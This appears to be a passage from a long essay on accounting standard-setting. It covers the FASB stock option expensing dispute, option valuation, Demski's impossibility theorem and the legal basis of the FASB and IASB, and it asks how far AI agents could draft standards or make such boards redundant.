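The IASB will face the problem of invented respondents in a consultation where the number of responses matters more than usual. In 2027 it plans to ask the public, jointly with its sister board for sustainability standards, what to work on over the following years. *International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) and International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) Technical Update* (Esterer, McGeachin and colleagues, 2026) describes this plan and lists the use of generative AI among the subjects on which the IASB needs research. When the FASB ran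 a similar exercise in 2025, its staff reported which topics respondents most wanted it to prioritize, and hedge accounting was near the top, according to CFO Dive. A few hundred invented respondents could move a topic up or down such a list without offering any new argument.

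## The stock option dispute and the limits of a best accounting standard

The FASB faced a mass letter-writing campaign long before language models could write the letters. In June 1993 it proposed that US companies count employee stock options as an expense. It received 1,786 letters, about 1,000 of them form letters, and most of the writers objected. The Senate sided with the companies, the board retreated, and the expense did not become mandatory until 2005. An AI agent might have helped with the part of the dispute about how to value the options. The rest was about who would gain and who would lose, and a 1973 theorem shows why no calculation can settle that by itself.

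### An option worth $17.15 and an expense of zero

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share of the company later at a price fixed now. Suppose the share price and the fixed price are both $50 today. If the share rises to $70, the employee can buy it for $50 and gain $20. If it stays below $50, the employee lets the option lapse. Employees typically have to stay about three years before they can use their options.

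Under a 1972 rule, the cost of an ordinary option was the share price on the day of the grant minus the fixed price. Both were $50, so the cost was zero and the company never reported an expense. An option that also depended on a sales target produced an expense if the share price rose, although the extra condition could only make the option less valuable. The FASB's chairman, Dennis Beresford (1993), complained in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman that this had discouraged companies from tying options to performance.

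FASB's *Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (1995), the standard that ended the first round of the dispute, works through the example of Company S. It gives its employees 900,000 options with a fixed price of $50, which they can use after three years. Company S expects 3% of the employees to leave each year and lose their options, so about 821,406 options will remain (900,000 × 0.97³). A standard pricing formula values each one at $17.15. The cost is spread over the three years of work:

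821,406 × $17.15 ≈ $14.09 million

$14.09 million / 3 ≈ $4.70 million a year

$4.70 million × (1 − 0.34) ≈ $3.10 million a year, after tax at 34%

If Company S would otherwise earn $12 million a year after tax, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Reported profit | Where the cost of the options appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 rule | $12.0 million | Nowhere |
| 1993 proposal and 2004 standard | About $8.9 million | In the profit figure |
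| 1995 standard, if the company keeps the old method | $12.0 million | In a note, which also gives the $8.9 million |

The expense cuts the profit by 26%. At a company earning $90 million, the same options would cut profit by only 3.4%. *On the Accounting Valuation of Employee Stock Options* (Rubinstein, 1994) cites a Coopers & Lybrand study of 27 firms that found similar average cuts, 26.5% for emerging firms and 3.4% for mature ones.

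Some opponents concluded that options cost the company nothing because no cash leaves it when it grants them. The FASB replied that employees work in exchange for options, so leaving them out understates what the company pays. Its example was three companies that each report $6 million in pay. Company A pays only cash, while options make up 20% of total pay at Company B and 40% at Company C. Total pay is therefore $7.5 million at B (6/0.8) and $10 million at C (6/0.6), but an investor comparing the accounts would think all three companies spend the same.

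Opponents also argued that options already reduce earnings per share by adding to the number of shares, so recording them as an expense would count them twice. The board answered that nobody objects when a company sells new shares to pay wages, which also lowers profit and increases the number of shares.

### Eighty-eight votes to nine

Before the board published its proposal, it received more than 450 letters in 1992 and early 1993, mostly opposing its tentative decisions. In April 1993 the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted the head of a biotechnology company whose 100 employees all had options. He was willing to describe the options in a footnote but thought putting an arbitrary number on them made no sense. The president of the United Shareholders Association saw no need for the expense either, so the dispute was not simply between companies and investors.

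In March 1994 employees held a protest rally in Silicon Valley. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* reproduces a memo for the event that blamed "7 FASB Bureaucrats" for threatening the area's security. The board also held six days of public hearings that month, at which 73 organizations testified.

Lieberman had already introduced a bill that would have stopped the SEC from requiring or permitting the expense. On 3 May 1994 the Senate held what Rubinstein describes as its first debate on financial accounting standards. It passed a non-binding resolution against the proposal by 88 votes to nine. According to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98*, 43 Republicans and 45 Democrats voted for it, and all nine opponents were Democrats. The Senate passed a second resolution urging Congress not to damage the board's objectivity by legislating accounting rules. In July the six largest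 accounting firms jointly asked the board to withdraw the proposal and require more disclosure instead.

The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported the FASB but now advised it not to risk its own future. In December the board gave in. The 1995 standard encouraged companies to report the expense, but let them keep the 1972 method if they disclosed in a note what their profit would have been with the expense included. Few companies chose to report it. The board acknowledged that it had chosen disclosure to end a divisive debate, not because it thought this was the best accounting, and that the dispute had come to threaten private standard-setting. Two of the seven members dissented because the expense was optional.

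### The same method ten years later

Opinion shifted after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Over the next few years, about 750 public companies began expensing stock options voluntarily or announced that they would. According to a statement by senators, quoted in *CFO*, Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told a Senate hearing in 2002 that the 1994 intervention had let companies like his inflate their reported profits. In April 2003 the FASB voted unanimously to make the expense mandatory (*FASB Votes to Expense Stock Options*, Accounting Today, 2003).

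Congress tried to intervene again in 2004, when the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that limited the expense to options held by a company's five top executives. The bill would also have let newly incorporated companies wait three years, according to Internet News' *House Votes to Block Stock Option Expensing*. But the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Richard Shelby, opposed it, and Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) reported that the Senate was unlikely to consider it. Levitt had come to regret his advice to the board, and this time the SEC supported the FASB throughout. The IASB had issued a similar standard in February 2004.

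The final standard, FASB's *Share-Based Payment* (2004), took effect for most listed companies in financial periods beginning after 15 June 2005. Its method of valuing options is similar in most respects to the one the board had encouraged but not required in 1995, so better mathematics can't be the main reason the proposal failed in 1994 and succeeded in 2004. The bigger changes were in the companies' reputation, the SEC's position and the number of companies that already reported the expense.

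### How far apart two estimates can be

The technical disagreement was nevertheless real. The value of $17.15 comes from the Black-Scholes formula, adjusted for dividends:

value = S·e^(−qT)·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r − q + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the fixed price and T the expected number of years before employees use the option. The interest rate is r, the dividend yield is q, and σ is the volatility, a measure of how much the share's yearly return varies. N(d) is the share of a bell curve that lies below d. The first term is the present value of the share the employee may receive, and the second is the present value of the price the employee may pay. Both allow for the chance that the employee never uses the option. For Company S, S and K are $50, T is six years, r is 7.5%, q is 2.5% and σ is 30%:

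43.04 × 0.7810 − 31.88 × 0.5163 ≈ $17.15

The company knows S and K, but it has to forecast dividends, volatility and its employees' behaviour years ahead. Rubinstein calculated how much the first two matter for a ten-year option on a $100 share:

| Forecast that changes | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield of 4.5%, 3.5% or 2.5% | $30.33 | $35.59 | $41.61 |
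| Volatility of 25%, 30% or 35% | $32.67 | $35.59 | $38.49 |

Employee options are harder to value than traded options because employees can't sell them and often exercise them early. Rubinstein's model needed 16 inputs, including an employee's other wealth and dislike of risk. He used it to show that a company aiming for a high option value could report almost twice as much as a similar company aiming for a low one. This is a serious objection to the standard, which was meant to make similar companies report similar profits. The paper grew out of consulting work for Intel, but it didn't simply argue Intel's case, since Rubinstein also called the companies' warnings about share prices and lost growth seriously flawed.

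The FASB replied that pensions and bad loans also require uncertain estimates, and that zero was not a reasonable estimate of an option's value. This reply works if the formula gives less than double the option's true value, because its result is then closer to the truth than zero. If an option is really worth $10, for example, a formula that gives $20 is wrong by $10, and so is an expense of zero.

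One study found an error right at that limit. Thermo Electron, a company that took part in the debate, compared the model's values with market prices for 20 warrants, which are long-lived options that investors trade. The model overvalued the 16 warrants on shares without dividends by about 100% on average, but it undervalued the other four by about 23%. Twenty warrants are too few to establish a typical error, but the study suggests that simple forecasts from past data could be very poor.

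Rubinstein suggested that the board consider waiting until employees use their options and recording the actual gain as the expense. In the Company S example, more employees leave than expected and 747,526 options remain. If employees use them all when the share price is $70, they gain $20 per option, and the expense is 747,526 × $20 ≈ $15 million. The company doesn't need a formula to estimate the options' value. But it would record the expense years after the work it paid for, and the amount would depend on the share price when employees used their options. At $150 a share, it would be about $75 million. The board rejected this method.

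### The interests behind the technical arguments

The reaction to that alternative helps separate worries about accuracy from worries about profit. Many opponents complained that the board's estimate would never be corrected to match what employees gained. Only waiting until employees used their options would do this, but the board found that the same people were generally "adamantly opposed" to it. Some companies also used pricing models to decide how many options to grant, then argued that the models were too inaccurate for their accounts. This was partly defensible, since a figure that changes reported profit may need to be more reliable than one used for planning. Even so, there was little objection to publishing the estimates in a note, which people worried only about accuracy should also have opposed.

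The companies had other reasons to object. A young technology company might have to report a quarter less profit, and many such companies told the board that they could not have attracted staff without options. Rubinstein thought that some firms also wanted to hide the full amount they paid their executives.

Companies had lobbied this way before. In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, Watts and Zimmerman (1978) tried to predict a company's position on a standard from its interests, such as taxes, regulation, managers' pay and political attention. They predicted that large firms would favour a change that lowered their reported earnings, because high profits can attract attention from politicians. Other firms would oppose a change if the extra bookkeeping cost more than lobbying against it. Companies' submissions on an FASB proposal about inflation fitted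 these predictions. In the options dispute, the largest cuts in reported earnings fell on young firms, which had little reason to want lower reported profits.

Research on auditors gives some reason to doubt that the accounting firms wrote their joint letter as a favour to their clients. *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury, 2014) examined the largest firms' letters on nearly every FASB standard from 1973 to 2006. It found that auditors complained more about unreliable figures in periods when they faced more lawsuits and the SEC enforced its rules more strictly. It found no evidence that clients' wish for flexible rules influenced the letters. Auditors who have to approve an estimate built on 16 uncertain inputs have their own reasons to worry. But a pattern over 34 years can't show why six firms signed one letter in 1994, and that letter did mention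 that many companies expected to cut back their option plans.

Beresford replied to all these interests that accounts should be neutral. Quoting the board's earlier comparison of accounts to scales and speedometers, he said most people would object if somebody secretly adjusted a scale to encourage them to lose weight. He also pointed to the US savings banks of the 1970s and 1980s. Regulators had changed accounting rules to make troubled banks look healthier, which many observers believed had delayed action and hidden the size of the problem.

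This is a good argument against hiding a cost that everyone knows about. It is less helpful for choosing between two honest reports that each leave out something different, because a company's accounts, unlike a scale that only has to measure weight, could measure many things.

### Demski's theorem

Joel Demski, an American accounting theorist, stated this problem precisely in *The General Impossibility of Normative Accounting Standards* (1973). He treated an accounting standard as a way of sorting a company's possible states into groups. A reader of the accounts learns which group the company is in, but can't tell the states within that group apart. Judged by reported profit alone, two companies that differed only in whether they granted options were in the same group under the 1972 rule but in different groups under the 1993 proposal.

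Each user of the accounts has a decision to make, such as whether to lend. After reading the accounts, the user picks the action with the best average result for the states that remain possible. The value of a standard to that user is

V = Σ over groups [ best action's Σ over states in the group of p(state) × payoff(action, state) ]

where p is the probability the user gives to each state. Demski's result concerns information that costs nothing. Standard X is at least as good as standard Y for every possible user only if X separates every pair of states that Y separates.

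The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose X draws all of Y's distinctions and perhaps more. Any user can ignore the extra detail and act exactly as under Y, so nobody does worse with X.
2. Suppose X misses one distinction, so that two states share a group under X but not under Y. Imagine a user who wins $1 for correctly naming which of these two states has occurred. Under Y this user always wins when either occurs, but under X the user has to guess. This user prefers Y.

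If each standard draws a distinction that the other misses, the second step applies in both directions, so some possible user prefers X, another prefers Y, and no ranking holds for everyone.

### A lender and a buyer

A hypothetical company may or may not have the cash to repay a loan next year, and its new product may or may not work. The four combinations are equally likely. A bank is deciding whether to lend to the company, and another firm is deciding whether to buy it. The buyer would pay off the company's debts whether or not the company had the cash, so it cares only about the product. Either the bank or the buyer can decline and get zero. These are their gains and losses, in millions of dollars, if they go ahead.

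| State | Cash to repay? | Product works? | Lender's result | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | +10 | +20 |
| 2 | Yes | No | +10 | −30 |
| 3 | No | Yes | −30 | +20 |
| 4 | No | No | −30 | −30 |

Standard A reports on cash, so it separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. Standard B reports on the product, so it separates states 1 and 3 from states 2 and 4.

Under A, the lender lends only when the company has cash. This happens half the time and earns $10 million, so A is worth 0.5 × 10 = $5 million to the lender. The buyer still faces an even chance that the product works. Buying would bring (20 − 30)/2 = −$5 million on average, so the buyer doesn't buy and gains nothing from A. Under B, the buyer buys only when the product works and gains 0.5 × 20 = $10 million on average. The lender still can't tell whether the company has cash. Lending would bring (10 − 30)/2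 = −$10 million on average, so the lender doesn't lend.

Both reports are completely accurate, and an auditor could confirm every word. But the lender wants A and the buyer wants B.

An obvious solution is to publish both. The combined report separates all four states and is worth $5 million to the lender and $10 million to the buyer, as much as each one's preferred standard, but it costs more to produce. If the company already reports on its product and adding a report on its cash would cost $6 million, its shareholders would pay that to give the lender a benefit worth $5 million. Someone has to decide whether that is worthwhile, and the answer depends on how much a lender's dollar counts relative to a shareholder's.

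The 1995 compromise tried to give readers both figures, since a careful reader could find the old profit on the main page and the new one in a note. In Demski's terms, this draws the same distinctions as deducting the expense from profit and disclosing the amount separately. His theorem therefore doesn't explain why people fought so hard over where the number appeared. The explanation must lie in things the theorem leaves out, such as readers who skip the notes or bonuses that depend on the headline profit. The FASB insisted that a note was no substitute for including the expense, because many investors could not or would not make the adjustment themselves.

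### The replies to Demski

R. J. Chambers objected that, if Demski was right, universities should stop teaching accounting and it should no longer count as a learned profession. He compared accounting with chemistry just over 200 years earlier, when chemists had a disagreement about combustion that they later resolved. The comparison suits questions such as what an option is worth, which better models and data can help answer, but not the choice between A and B, because the lender and the buyer already agree on all the facts.

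Barry Cushing tried in 1977 to show that an optimal principle is possible if accountants take one controversy at a time. Mary Bejan quotes his definition, under which a principle is optimal if it gives every user an expected payoff at least as high as any alternative would, with the principles in all other areas held constant. This test settles some cases. If the company in the example could report on its cash for free, adding that report to B would help the lender and leave the buyer as well off as before. But if A and B are the only options, neither passes the test.

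In a comment on the article, Bejan questioned how far it could predict the effects of making information public. The buyer's $20 million gain, for example, assumed that the company's price stayed the same. If the owners also read that the product works, they can ask for up to $20 million more, which could eliminate the buyer's gain. Someone who already knew this privately may even lose from the publication. Cushing replied that his analysis counts all members of society as users, which would include the owners. That makes the test fairer but harder to pass, because a standard fails if even one person loses.

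In 1980, Michael Bromwich examined the other half of Cushing's approach, solving one problem at a time. He found that this produces the best set of accounts for an individual only under fairly restrictive conditions on that person's preferences. Suppose a third user, an investor, gains $20 million in state 1, when the company has cash and the product works, and loses $30 million in each of the other states. Report A shows whether the company has cash, but even when it does, investing would lose $5 million on average, so A alone is worth nothing. B alone is worth nothing for the same reason. Together they reveal state 1, which occurs a quarter of the time, and are worth 0.25 × $20 million = $5 million. A board that judged the two reports separately would conclude that neither was useful to this investor.

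The problem disappears if the value of knowing about cash does not depend on what other information the accounts contain. Bromwich thought that more standards might also be comparable if preferences are separable in this way. He concluded that boards need to consider related standards together when preferences are not separable.

Given these replies, accounting theory is still useful. A board can reject a standard if another draws more distinctions at no extra cost and harms nobody, and it can sometimes treat a question in isolation. But Demski's result still holds when each of two standards informs someone the other does not and publishing both would cost too much.

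### What an AI would still need to know

An AI could choose between A and B easily if somebody told it how much each user counts. It would give each user a weight w and look for the standard with the highest total:

total = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … − cost

If A and B cost the same, the result depends on the weights:

| Lender's weight | Buyer's weight | A | B | Better standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | B |
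| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 10 | A |

An agent would be well suited to this search because the total is a fixed score. A program can check all 15 ways to group four states, or all 115,975 ways to group ten. Twenty states can be grouped in more than 50 trillion ways, so an agent would have to search selectively, much as others have searched for formulas that predict stock returns.

An AI could also help estimate the payoffs, but it would face the same lobbying as the FASB. If it asked companies how much a new rule would hurt them, those that oppose the rule would have reason to exaggerate. Their behaviour may be better evidence than their answers. For instance, the AI could notice that a company calls a pricing model useless in its comment letter but uses the same model to set its managers' pay.

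Data can't supply the weights, however, until somebody has chosen a rule. Suppose the lender's $5 million would be shared by 50,000 savers, while the buyer's $10 million would go to one rich family. Counting every dollar equally favours B, while counting the people who benefit favours A. Even if an AI found out exactly who the savers are and what the money would mean to them, it would still need a rule for counting the benefits. It could predict what the public or a board would choose, but then its weights would come from them.

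Voting doesn't require anyone to write down a weight, but it can still fail to identify a best standard. Suppose three equally large groups rank standards X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the first group ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by two groups to one, Y beats Z by the same margin, and so does Z over X. Whichever standard is in force, a majority wants to replace it.

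*On the Possibility of Socially-Accepted Accounting Standards* (Magee, Bertomeu and Schneider, 2016) studies a more general version in which voters know the value of their own assets. If any standard is allowed, none is stable, however large a majority is needed to change it. If every standard must classify better news at least as favourably as worse news, full disclosure is the only stable standard at a suitable majority requirement, which is about 63% under many common assumptions. The FASB requires four votes out of seven (57%) and the IASB nine out of 14 (64%), but their voters are appointed board members, while the model's voters are the people whose assets the accounts describe.

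## Whether accounting standards boards could become redundant

The seven members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) hold no public office, but companies follow the standards they vote for because a government regulator accepts those standards. Writing better standards would therefore not be enough for an AI system to displace the board. The board would become redundant only if someone with legal power stopped relying on it or the people who use accounts stopped needing common standards.

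### Where a standard gets its force

Federal law gives the SEC the power to decide how listed companies prepare their accounts, and the SEC has relied on the FASB since 1973. After Enron collapsed, Congress set conditions for this arrangement in section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In a policy statement the following year, the SEC (2003) found that the FASB met them. A standard-setter must:

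- be a private organization
- have trustees who serve the public interest, most of whom have had no ties to an accounting firm for at least two years
- get its funding in the way the Act prescribes
- have procedures for dealing promptly with new problems, by majority vote of its members
- consider the need to keep standards up to date, and how far to align them with international ones

The SEC must also conclude that the organization can make financial reporting more accurate and better protect investors. Companies must then follow the organization's standards unless the SEC directs otherwise.

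These conditions do not specify who must research a problem or write the text, and the FASB already ratifies other people's work. When the SEC wrote its statement, the board's Emerging Issues Task Force had about 13 part-time members, mostly unpaid, from accounting firms, companies, investment analysis and universities. Once the board ratified the task force's answers, companies could rely on them. Under present law, AI agents could draft similar answers, summarize comment letters and advise the board on how to vote.

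An AI program probably could not vote as a member of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a majority vote of "members" without defining the word, but FASB members are full-time employees, and a program can't hold a job. Congress would probably have to change the law before a program could take a seat.

Replacing the FASB with another organization might be easier. The SEC notes that the Act does not stop it from writing standards itself or limit how many private bodies it may recognize. The conditions for recognition set no minimum number of members, so a new organization with three members, suitable trustees and a large team of AI agents could in principle ask for it. The SEC could designate that organization instead of the FASB without a vote in Congress, and the organization would then qualify for the funding that the U.S. Code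 provides for the designated standard-setter.

The European Union keeps more control over each standard. A 2002 regulation requires listed companies to use IFRS Accounting Standards in their group accounts, but a new standard becomes law only after the EU has endorsed it. An advisory group studies the standard, a committee of member states votes on it, and the European Parliament and the Council can object. The standard must be compatible with a true and fair view of a company's finances, serve the European public good, and produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. Endorsing the IASB's lease standard took about 21 months, from January 2016 to October 2017. The EU can also leave out parts of a standard, as it did in 2004 with some passages on financial instruments that European banks had opposed.

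| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for research, drafting, summaries and advice | No new law | No new law |
| Let a program vote on standards | Probably new law | A change to the IASB's constitution, but the EU could refuse to endorse the results |
| Replace the board with another private body | A decision by the SEC, if the body meets the conditions | New law, because the 2002 regulation names the IASB |
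| Have public officials write the standards | A decision by the SEC, under its existing powers | New law |

### A board that only ratifies

The IFRS Foundation already lets its sustainability board work partly in this way. In 2022 the board took over the SASB Standards, which suggest what companies in each industry should disclose. A small group of members works out changes with the staff, and the full board ratifies them in public by the same supermajority it needs for any other standard. The public still gets the usual 120 days to comment.

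The IFRS Foundation chose this process to save time, and thought it suitable partly because companies do not have to apply the SASB Standards. If the standards become compulsory, the normal process will apply. So the Foundation has accepted ratification only for voluntary standards, even though board members do the drafting.

How much a board decides by ratifying a standard depends on what it is shown. Suppose an agent considers 40 definitions of a lease and sends the board only the one it ranks highest. Members can check the wording of that draft, but they can't tell which companies would have preferred the other 39, or why. They could judge better if the agent sent them four drafts, each with the best case for it and a list of who would pay more. Members would still have to choose among the four, because, as Demski's theorem shows, the best choice depends on how much weight each user is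 given.

A board that approved whatever it received could also get into legal trouble. The SEC expects the FASB to use independent judgment and said it would revise its policy statement if the board stopped meeting its expectations. Members can exercise that judgment only if they know enough to reject a polished draft. If junior accountants stop learning through routine analysis, as Barckow fears, such members may become harder to find.

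A board with good AI agents might need far fewer technical staff, and perhaps fewer members, but it would still need people to make the choices and vote.

### How much time faster drafting would save

Suppose that a standard takes 36 months, of which nine are analysis and drafting. If agents do that part ten times as fast, it takes 0.9 months and the whole project takes

27 + 0.9 = 27.9 months

That is 22.5% less time, or a speed-up of 1.29, as the bottleneck formula gives for a 25% share of the work. The other 27 months are not all alike, however. Here is one way they might divide, with invented figures:

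| Part of the project | Now | Faster drafting only | Faster drafting and less waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and drafting | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Public comment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Meetings with companies, investors and auditors | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Board discussion and votes | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Waiting for staff, meeting slots and other projects | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Total months | 36 | 27.9 | 17.9 |

Nobody's consent depends on the time a project spends waiting for staff. If agents freed enough staff to eliminate most of that waiting, and gave board members better papers so that they needed fewer meetings, the project would take half as long without reducing the public's time to comment. The FASB took seven years to publish a proposal on interim disclosures after adding the topic to its agenda, which suggests that real projects contain plenty of such waiting. The few months of public comment can't explain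 that delay because they come after the proposal is published.

The comment period for a proposed standard could become shorter. Companies use it to test the proposal on their own figures, discuss the results and agree on a letter. AI could make the testing much faster, at least for companies with good records, but a trade association with 200 members would still have to find out what they think.

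Faster drafting could also create a new backlog. If agents let a board publish three times as many proposals, companies and investors would have three times as many to answer, and the same few members would have to decide on them all.

### The amendment of October 2008

The IASB's response to the financial crisis showed how quickly people can change a standard without AI. Banks had to report many of their investments at market prices, which were collapsing. US rules let banks reclassify some of these assets in rare circumstances, but the IASB's standard, IAS 39, did not. European governments demanded the same relief for their banks, and the European Commission was prepared to make its own change to the standard for Europe.

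On 13 October 2008, the IASB amended IAS 39 with the trustees' agreement, without publishing a draft or inviting comments. Two members dissented. The EU endorsed the amendment two days later.

The change let banks stop using market prices for some assets, and they could backdate the decision to 1 July if they acted before November. Suppose a bank held two bonds, each worth €100 million on 1 July. By 30 September one had fallen to €80 million and the other had risen to €105 million. Under the old rule, the bank would have reported a loss of €15 million. Under the new one, it could choose to reclassify just the bond that had fallen, at its July value, and report a gain of €5 million. It would still have to record a loss if the borrower looked unlikely to pay, but not because the market price had dropped.

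The board had to clarify the dates in November and issue another amendment in March 2009 to settle how the change affected derivatives inside other contracts. A comment period might have caught both problems. A team of AI agents told to look for gaps in the draft and ways to exploit it might have caught them too, and could have reported back the same day. Finding such problems is the part of consultation that machines are most likely to replace.

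An agent could also have predicted that investors would object to the backdating, but its prediction would not have given them a chance to object or obliged the board to answer them before it acted. The trustees later changed the IASB's constitution so that a comment period could be shortened in an emergency but never eliminated. They evidently thought that acting so quickly had done the board some harm, though we can't tell from one amendment made in a banking crisis how many days of consultation are enough.

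### Investors who calculate their own profit figures

Common standards would matter less if every investor had an AI system that could read a company's raw records and calculate whatever the investor wanted. Hugh Shields, a technology consultant to ICAS, the Scottish chartered accountants' institute, gives a version of this forecast in ICAS's *CAs and the age of AI*. He imagines the world's largest company completing its annual accounts at one minute past midnight and the auditors finishing 30 seconds later. By then, he argues, analysts with enough data and computing power will already know how the company has done. He concludes there may be no accounting standards "as we know them" by 2050.

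Shields has a good case against the profit figure. In the same set of accounts, a company may report a building at its 1995 purchase price and its shares in another company at today's price. Standard profit figures are also not adjusted for risk or general inflation. An investor who could recalculate everything on a consistent basis might well learn more.

The future he expects still includes a good deal of standard-setting, though. He expects companies to keep double-entry books and measure everything at fair value, roughly what an asset would sell for. Somebody would have to define fair value for a half-built factory or a patent that nobody is trying to buy. The stock option dispute showed how far apart two estimates can be when there is no market price. Waymire and Basu's *The Social Value of FASB* cites Stephen Penman's conclusion that fair value works worst when a company creates value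 by using its assets rather than from changes in their market prices. The price a bakery could get for its ovens, for example, is a poor measure of whether people like its bread.

Investors who use private accounting measures can still compare companies if each investor applies the same rule to all of them, which weakens the usual objection that such measures would destroy comparability. Suppose a company sells a machine with two years of service for $120,000. One investor's system counts all of it as revenue at once, and another counts $100,000 now and $10,000 in each of the next two years. The second system only works for companies that record the service separately, so common rules would still have to specify what companies record and in how much detail.

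Companies would also resist publishing the records. A supplier could look up what its customers pay its rivals, and employees could look up one another's salaries. If data cost nothing to release, Demski's theorem would support releasing all of it. But releasing it would expose trade secrets, and someone would have to decide who bears that cost. A standards board might then spend its time on access to data instead of formulas for calculating profit.

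Current tools have not made accounting standards boards redundant. An investment firm showed the FASB software that could compile figures without digital labels, but the software took those figures from accounts that companies had prepared under existing standards.

Waymire and Basu point out that auditing became important historically because owners used accounts to supervise managers and because contracts relied on those accounts. Managers whose pay and promotion depend on results have a reason to exaggerate them. Raw data does not solve this, since a manager can invent an invoice as well as inflate a profit. An auditor can check that the invoice matches a delivery and a payment, but needs an agreed rule to decide whether the company should already count a payment that is still due.

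Suppose a loan contract lets a bank demand its money back if a company's debt exceeds three times its yearly earnings. The company owes $300 million. Its own system calculates earnings of $110 million, a ratio of 2.7, while the bank's system calculates $90 million, a ratio of 3.3. Two investors can disagree like this and both be satisfied, but a court has to decide whether the company has broken the contract. The parties need to agree in advance on a measure that neither can change later.

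The bank and the company could set that measure without a board, by writing a formula into the contract or naming a particular program and version. Lenders and borrowers already often define their own version of earnings, and AI would make this cheaper. But these definitions usually start from standard accounts and list the adjustments, because defining every item from scratch would take much longer. The more often people copied the same formula, the more it would resemble an accounting standard set without a public process.

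### What the FASB's standards are worth to investors

These arguments explain why people need common rules, but not why the FASB has to write them. Waymire and Basu think there is at best weak evidence that the board's standards benefit investors, and they ask whether it is time to end its monopoly.

The best evidence they could find is a 2018 study by Khan, Li, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam, who examined 138 standards from 1973 to 2009. For each, they measured how far share prices moved around the key dates, beyond what general market movements would explain. If investors expected a standard to help them more than it cost, prices should have risen. For 104 of the standards, the average reaction was not statistically significant. The average across all 138 was −0.07%, also too small to distinguish from zero.

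The other 34 standards do seem to have mattered, since chance alone would produce only about seven significant results out of 138 at a 5% threshold, or about 14 at a 10% threshold. Some standards probably raised company values and others lowered them, leaving an average close to zero, which is still a poor record for a board that exists largely to serve investors.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The FASB discusses its plans in public for years, so investors may have changed their minds about a company long before the dates in the study, although the study looks at more than the final vote. More importantly, it measures the effect of adding one standard to a large body of existing ones. A new standard may add little when the others are already in place, so the study can't show what would happen if the whole set disappeared. It also covers only shareholders, not lenders or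 employees.

Waymire and Basu also criticize how the FASB uses research. The board once published surveys of academic work on its new projects and commissioned reports from academics, but both series ended in the early 1990s because members showed little interest. Since 2009, its parent foundation has had a process for reviewing standards after they take effect. Waymire and Basu say the board still comes nowhere near measuring the standards' net benefits.

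AI could expose a weakness in the present system instead of replacing it. For decades the board could reasonably say that studies of costs and benefits were slow and expensive. If agents can produce a passable study for a few hundred dollars, that excuse becomes less convincing. The board would then have to explain why it adopted a standard the studies did not support, or why it thought the studies were wrong.

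Automated analysis also makes competition between standards more practical. The SEC can recognize several standard-setting bodies, but investors would find it tedious to compare companies that use different rules. An AI system could translate accounts from one standard to another if companies disclosed enough detail. But companies might choose the standard that made their results look best, so competition would help only if investors recognized this and demanded higher returns from those companies.

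### The case for closer public control

Other critics want to keep the FASB but give it less power. In *Rethinking Private Ordering*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Duke law professor Steven Schwarcz distinguishes two ways to delegate public work to private experts. Under full delegation, the experts' rules take effect unless the government objects, while under limited delegation the government must approve each rule they propose. The FASB has full delegation in practice, because the SEC rarely uses its veto.

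Schwarcz argues that this arrangement leaves too much power with people with interests of their own. Most FASB members have been accountants or prepared companies' accounts, and he thinks they tend to favour rules that make those jobs easier. The board has spent much of the past decade simplifying requirements, while investors waited for better information on cash flows and intangible assets that companies develop themselves. In 2022, the SEC's acting chief accountant, Paul Munter, publicly complained about the slow pace.

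Schwarcz also blames rigid standards for some famous failures. One rule let a company leave a separate entity's debt off its balance sheet if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the entity's capital. An entity with $100 million in assets needed only $3 million from outsiders to keep up to $97 million of debt off the company's balance sheet. Enron used such entities and complied with the 3% rule in all but one instance. An AI system told to find the cheapest way around a proposed rule might have found this one quickly, but the board would still have had to want a stricter rule.

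His remedy is for the SEC to endorse each standard before it takes effect, much as he says the UK does with its own. This would suit a board that relied heavily on AI. If a machine wrote most of a standard and a private board approved it after a short discussion, companies could fairly ask which public official was responsible, and with an endorsement they could point to the SEC officials who gave it.

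The history of accounting standards gives less support to his claim that endorsement would protect the board from special interests. In 1994 the strongest pressure on behalf of companies came from the Senate, and in 2008 the EU pushed for the relief that it then endorsed in two days. Waymire and Basu cite research by Bischof, Daske and Sextroh on political intervention in two other disputes, over stock options in 2003–04 and fair values in 2008–09. The research found that ideology best explained what members of Congress did when the debate was about economic consequences, while lobbying by special interests best explained it when the debate was about technical questions. A public endorsement makes it clearer who is responsible, but it also gives lobbyists another place to apply pressure and would lengthen every project.

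### Government rules drafted by AI

The SEC could go further and write the standards itself, with AI supplying the expertise it now gets from the FASB. The US Department of Transportation has come closest to trying this with its own regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees the previous month, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues, "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for its part.

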